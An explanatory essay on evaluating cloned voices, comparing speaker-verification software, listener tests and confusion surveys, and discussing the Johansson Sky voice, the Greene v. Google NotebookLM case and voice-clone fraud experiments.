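Suppose an evaluator uses one cloning service to make 200 clips in Helen's voice and puts them through four tests. A bank's speaker verification software accepts 85% of the clips. Strangers who hear a clip next to a genuine recording of Helen answer "same person" 80% of the time. Other strangers, who hear the clips alone, call 40% of them human. In a survey of Helen's colleagues, net confusion is 32 points. These results are invented, but all four could be true of the same clips.

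To compare the tests, the evaluator needs each test's result for Helen's real voice and for a voice that isn't hers. The last column of the table shows where the clone's result falls between those two, as a fraction of the distance from the other voice's result to Helen's.

| Test | Question it answers | Clone | Real Helen | Comparison voice | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker verification | Would this software let the caller in? | 85% | 98% | 1% (other people) | 87% |
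| Matching by strangers | Do these recordings sound like one person? | 80% | 95% | 10% (women of her age and accent) | 82% |
| Real or AI | Does this sound like a human being? | 40% | 70% | 20% (a generic AI voice) | 40% |
| Confusion survey | Do colleagues believe that Helen is speaking? | 46% | 82% | 14% (a clone of an unknown woman) | 47% |

The software's 85% and the matching listeners' 80% are close partly by luck. A stricter threshold would lower the software's figure, and less tidy recordings would probably lower the listeners' figure. The software and the listeners may also have accepted different clips. If each clip convinced either every listener or none, anywhere from 65% to 80% of the clips could have passed both tests.

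The acceptance rate drops from 80% to 40% because the listeners were asked a different question. Someone matching voices can hear a slight metallic sound and still decide that the speaker is Helen, while someone listening for AI will conclude from the same sound that the voice is fake. The 40% also understates how well the AI voice imitated Helen, because the listeners who were checking for AI accepted only 70% of her real recordings.

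Helen's colleagues have a harder task than the strangers who match voices. The strangers have just heard a genuine recording of her, but her colleagues have to think of her unprompted, and some of them hardly know her voice, so only 46% believe the clone is Helen. The evaluator then subtracts the control group's 14%, which lowers the survey figure to 32 points. Subtracting the matching test's own control figure would lower its 80% to 70 points.

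A bank that answers every call with an automated system should use the first result, because no person will hear the clone. A court considering whether an imitation caused confusion needs the survey. The real-or-AI result would matter most to a broadcaster that wants to know whether its audience would notice a synthetic presenter.

### Imitations that reverse the order

The software was the easiest judge to fool in this example, but it could be the hardest with another imitation. The table gives some likely results, which are predictions, not measurements.

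| Imitation | Verification software | People |
|---|---|---|
| A caricature that exaggerates Helen's pauses and rising pitch | Rejects it | Colleagues name her at once, but few think she is speaking |
| Helen's tone of voice with somebody else's rhythm | Accepts it | Strangers match it to her, but close colleagues may not |
| An excellent clone of an employee who started last week | Accepts it | Few colleagues can say whose voice it is |
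| A poor clone on a crackling line that mentions the right supplier | Rejects it | Many believe it because of what it says |

A mimic can caricature Helen by exaggerating the speech habits people associate with her, without reproducing the sound of her throat and mouth. Carbonneau and colleagues found that speaker embeddings contain little information about rhythm or changes in pitch, so these habits would barely raise the mimic's score from the software. Helen's colleagues would recognise her from the exaggerated habits, but they would also know from the exaggeration that it was a joke. The caricature would therefore be no use to a fraudster, though a law that protects recognisable voices might cover it.

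### When people and software score the same recordings

The best evidence on how far people and software agree comes from Tang and Groh, who had eleven speech models score the same 9,800 pairs of recordings that their listeners had judged. Because listeners' answers are partly random, Tang and Groh split the listeners at random into two halves and compared the results. They estimated from this that even a perfect model could explain only about 70% of the variation between pairs. The best model explained 61% of that 70%, or about 43% of the total, which is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.66.

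The model is a good substitute for a single listener, because it agreed with the majority more often than 72% of individual listeners did, but it is a mediocre substitute for a large panel. But 8,100 of the pairs included a blend of two people's voices, and only 400 consisted of a real recording and a clone of the same speaker, so the overall figure reflects blends more than the clones a fraudster would use.

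The models' accuracy at identifying speakers poorly predicted their agreement with people. The encoder resemblyzer had an equal error rate of 12%, yet it agreed with listeners as well as encoders with rates below 2%. Chen and colleagues had found much the same with real voices when they compared seven training methods within each of four types of network. In one type, encoders with lower error rates tended to agree more with listeners, and in another they tended to agree less, but with only seven encoders of each type, none of these patterns was distinguishable from chance.

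Tang and Groh suggest that banks could use a model trained on listeners' judgments to catch clones that pass ordinary verification but would sound to people like somebody else. This could help on an automated phone line, but the clones it caught would be the ones least likely to fool a person. The model might also reproduce listeners' mistakes. Listeners in the study rejected 31% of genuine pairs from separate recordings, and a bank could not turn away that many customers.

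Some published correlations are much higher. *S2SCORE* (2026) describes software that rates machine-translated speech, including how well the translation preserves the speaker's voice. Its scores correlated at about 0.86 with listeners' similarity ratings, compared with 0.41 for one of the encoders Chen and colleagues trained. However, Chen and colleagues used only pairs of different people, whose similarity is hard to rank, so the two figures don't show that one program is twice as good.

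Correlations also don't show what the methods disagree about. *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* compared the judgments of 67 listeners with the output of five encoders on the same clips of 40 Mandarin speakers, half of whom had heavy regional accents. Three commercial services had cloned each speaker's voice. The listener and encoder results broadly agreed about the services, with clones from AnyVoice and MiniMax rated closer to the originals than those from ElevenLabs.

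The listener and encoder results differed for accented speakers. Listeners thought the clones of accented speakers sounded less like the originals than the clones of standard speakers did. All five encoders also put the accented speakers' clones further from the originals, three of them by a statistically significant margin. But the accented speakers' genuine recordings also differed more from one another. After the researchers subtracted this natural variation, which is normally a sensible correction, the difference between the two groups disappeared for all five encoders.

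A likely explanation is that the clones lost some of the accent. Listeners found the clones easier to understand than the original recordings, and the improvement was larger for accented speakers. The two groups came from separate collections of recordings, though, so recording differences could have contributed. The researchers also excluded listeners from the accented speakers' own region, who might have been even quicker to notice a missing accent. If Helen has a strong regional accent, an evaluator should have people who share it listen to her clone, whatever the software reports.

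### Scarlett Johansson and the Sky voice

OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT voice called Sky in September 2023. When the company used Sky to demonstrate a new version of ChatGPT in May 2024, many people thought it sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. Johansson said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had twice approached her about licensing her voice, the last time two days before the launch, and that she had declined. Altman had posted the single word "her" on the day of the release. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was pausing Sky but that the company denied it was an imitation, saying the voice belonged to another professional actress.

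The American public radio network NPR asked a speech laboratory at Arizona State University to compare the voices, and Connecticut Public carried NPR's account in *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024). The lab used several AI models to compare Sky's voice in the demonstrations with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky's than 98% of the others.

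About a dozen actresses still sounded more like Sky than Johansson did. Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell often scored higher than her. The laboratory estimated that Sky and Johansson had vocal tracts of the same length, but Sky's pitch was slightly higher and its delivery more expressive, and Johansson's voice was a little breathier. Visar Berisha, who led the analysis, called the voices "similar but likely not identical".

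A second analysis seemed to find the opposite. IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match* (2024) reports that DeepMedia, a company that sells deepfake detection, found no evidence that Sky's voice matched Johansson's. Its chief executive, Rijul Gupta, thought it very unlikely that OpenAI had cloned her, but said only OpenAI knew whether it had used her voice.

The two analyses are compatible. The university ranked Johansson and other actresses by how similar they sounded to Sky, while DeepMedia looked for a match between two voices. A different actress who happened to sound like Johansson could produce both results. Based on documents, recordings and interviews, The Washington Post had already reported that OpenAI had hired such an actress. OpenAI says it hired her months before Altman first contacted Johansson.

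The 98% is also weaker evidence of copying than it appears. An actress chosen at random would have a 2% chance of ranking so high, but people proposed Johansson because they had already noticed a resemblance. If they had proposed Hathaway, the laboratory would have found a striking similarity there too. The result supports what listeners said they heard, but it can't show whether OpenAI wanted a voice like Johansson's or simply a warm, expressive one. The instructions given to the casting directors would be better evidence of that.

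Neither analysis measured what ChatGPT's users believed. IMS Legal Strategies' *AI Voices and the Right of Publicity* (2024) lists three surveys that either side could have used if Johansson had sued. A confusion survey would measure whether people thought she endorsed ChatGPT or had a connection with OpenAI. A fame survey would measure how many people know her voice. A materiality survey would measure whether believing the voice was hers influenced people's decision to use ChatGPT.

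For the confusion survey, the test group could hear Sky answer an ordinary question, and the control group could hear the same answer from another woman whose voice is similar in age and warmth. Coders should count the respondents who name Hathaway or Russell as well as those who name Johansson. If the three names came up equally often, Sky would remind people of a type of actress more than of one person.

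The survey would have had to take place before May 2024 to give an unbiased result. After that, some respondents would have named Johansson because they had read about the dispute. A control voice can't remove this effect, because the news linked her to Sky in particular.

### David Greene and the NotebookLM voice

In autumn 2024, a former colleague emailed David Greene, once a host of NPR's *Morning Edition*, which had some 13 million listeners, to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google. Google's research tool NotebookLM had just begun to turn users' documents into podcasts with two AI hosts, and the colleague thought the male host sounded very much like Greene. Friends and relatives sent Greene similar messages. He sued Google in a California court on 23 January 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *He spent decades perfecting his voice* (2026), Google calls the allegations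 baseless and says it based the voice on a paid professional actor.

In *Greene v. Google*, Greene (2026) cites as evidence a software comparison by an unnamed forensic company. The company compared the AI host's voice with recordings from two of his programmes and reported a confidence of 53% to 60%, on a scale from −100% to 100%. It regards any score above 50% as "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker.

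The neutral point on this scale is zero, so a score of 53% doesn't mean "barely better than a coin toss". Converting the scores to an ordinary percentage scale would give about 77% to 80%, but those figures wouldn't be probabilities either. To interpret the scores, a court would need to know how often the software gives such a score to a voice based on the person in question, and how often it gives one to a voice based on somebody who merely sounds similar.

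The company compared the AI voice with other NPR hosts and found little or no similarity, which suggests that the software wasn't just responding to a public-radio style of speaking. But Greene's colleagues may not sound like him. A harder test would use several dozen male presenters of his age and accent, together with AI voices based on actors whose identities are known.

Greene's lawyers also treat the score as evidence that Google trained its system on his voice, which is a different claim from saying that the two voices are similar. If Google's actor sounds like Greene, the score could be high even if Google never used a recording of Greene. Google could also have included his programmes among thousands of hours of training material and produced a voice that sounds nothing like his.

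Greene may not need to prove the training claim. Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copied recordings and so belonged under copyright law. In July 2026, Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sent it back to state court. His *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026) holds that Greene's claims concern the voice NotebookLM produces, not the recordings it may have been trained on. Breyer compared the case to one that the singer Bette Midler won on appeal in 1988, after Ford hired a sound-alike for a commercial.

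*Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 29 October 2026) reports that a California judge overruled Google's demurrer, an objection that a claim would fail even if everything alleged were true. The ruling lets the case continue without deciding whether the AI voice is the former host's.

Listeners' beliefs may therefore matter more than the forensic score. The law professor James Grimmelmann told reporters that Greene would have to show that enough listeners assume the voice is his to affect his reputation or earnings. So far the evidence comes mostly from people who noticed a resemblance and said so. Listeners who didn't recognize the voice had no reason to email Greene. People online have also guessed the podcaster Leo Laporte and the show *Armchair Expert*, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

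A confusion survey could play part of a NotebookLM podcast to people who might use the product and ask who, if anyone, the male host is. A control group would hear the same script from another man with the same friendly delivery and the same "uhs" and "likes". This would test an argument by Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, who thinks Greene may lose if a jury hears only a typical presenter's manner. If 12% of the test group and 10% of the control group named Greene, the result would support Eisgrau's argument. If the figures were 12% and 1%, the particular voice would account for nearly all of the confusion.

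A third group should hear the real Greene, since many NotebookLM users may never have listened to him. If only 15% recognised him and 12% thought the AI voice was his, the AI voice would be a very good imitation, though most users still wouldn't be confused. The surveyor should also report results for regular NPR listeners separately. As with Sky, news about the lawsuit will influence some answers, so respondents should say at the end whether they had heard of it.

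### People who aren't looking for fakes

In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters are thought to have received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to Barrington and colleagues, a magician made the recording with ElevenLabs for $150. We can't tell from the number of calls how many people believed the message or stayed home because of it. Measuring that would require a comparison with similar voters who received a different call.

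In experiments with cloned voices, the judges usually know that some of what they hear may be fake. In daily life, people generally assume that callers are who they say they are, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine calls the truth-default. This is reasonable because nearly all callers are honest, but it means that someone who can detect a cloned voice in a test may not detect one in a real call.

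We can estimate how much this matters from the real-or-AI test by Barrington and colleagues, in which listeners caught 61% of the clones but also doubted about a third of the genuine clips. Tom couldn't do his job if he doubted that many of his voicemails. Suppose he can tell real voices from cloned ones as well as those listeners did (a d-prime of 0.73) but doubts only 1% of genuine messages. He would then catch about 6% of the clones, or fewer than 1% if he doubted only one genuine message in a thousand.

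This is the best argument that tests with alert judges understate the danger, but it is a calculation, and direct evidence is scarce. Six of the 20 friends whom Wellyanto and colleagues deceived in the Personal Imitation Game said they had suspected an AI, but with so few people the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. These friends were also already looking for an impostor, though a human one, because they knew from the game that somebody might be pretending to be their friend.

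The experiments by Barrington and colleagues nearly compare warned and unwarned listeners, since only the real-or-AI group knew about the clones. But the two groups answered different questions, and the unwarned group had no way to report that a voice sounded artificial. An evaluator could make the comparison cheaply by playing the same message to two randomly assigned groups, warning one of them, and asking both an open question such as "Was there anything unusual about this message?" The share of the unwarned group that mentions a fake voice would measure unprompted suspicion.

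Laboratory tests make judges more alert by removing the default trust of daily life, but they also remove many of the things that protect people. Strangers who judge five-second clips don't know that Helen is on holiday, that she never leaves voicemails or that the firm's new suppliers need a second signature. Tom may find the request suspicious even if the voice sounds right to him, and he can ring Helen back. The rules of the Personal Imitation Game even forbade the personal questions that would have exposed an impostor fastest.

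Each side is right about a different outcome. People who aren't expecting a fake will almost certainly notice fewer synthetic voices than listeners in a test do. Whether they hand over money depends on the request and the organisation's rules, which a listening test doesn't measure.

### From believing to paying

Context can persuade people even when the voice resembles nobody they know. In a 1966 experiment by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, an unfamiliar man telephoned hospital nurses, said he was a doctor and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. The drug was a placebo. Of the 22 nurses, 21 were on their way to give it when the researchers stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would have refused.

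The experiment gives a reason not to rely on asking employees whether they *would* pay the supplier, but it doesn't show that people obey any confident caller. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated it with a familiar drug and let the nurses talk to their colleagues, and only two of 18 were ready to give the overdose. They had changed several things at once, so we can't tell which made the difference, but knowing the drug and being able to consult somebody are both plausible reasons. Tom's equivalents would be knowing the firm's payment rules and having a colleague at the next desk.

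Fraudsters try to remove those protections. In the alleged $129 million scheme, the confidentiality of the supposed deal gave employees a reason not to consult anyone, and the supposed lawyers could vouch for it. On a smaller scale, a call that displays Helen's name and sets a five o'clock deadline also discourages checking. A voice that would fail a careful listening test may be good enough when the rest of the call seems right, and even an excellent clone may add little to a story people already believe.

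A firm could measure how much the voice contributes by running a compliance test, with the consent and debriefing safeguards that any workplace deception needs. A random half of the employees would get the request in Helen's cloned voice, and the other half would get the same words, including "it's Helen", in an unknown woman's voice. The evaluator would block any real payment and count how many people started one, how many rang Helen to check and how many reported the message. Further groups could get the same call from an unknown number, or without a deadline.

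The results could look very different from those of the survey. Suppose that 46% of employees who hear the clone believe it is Helen, but most still follow the rule about second signatures, so only 3% start a payment, compared with 1% of those who hear the unknown woman. The clone triples the rate, but the difference is only two percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the evaluator would need about 770 people in each group, and only 50 people in Helen's firm can release payments. A firm of that size can measure whether its staff believe a clone, but it would have to pool its results with those of many other firms to learn how often that belief costs money.
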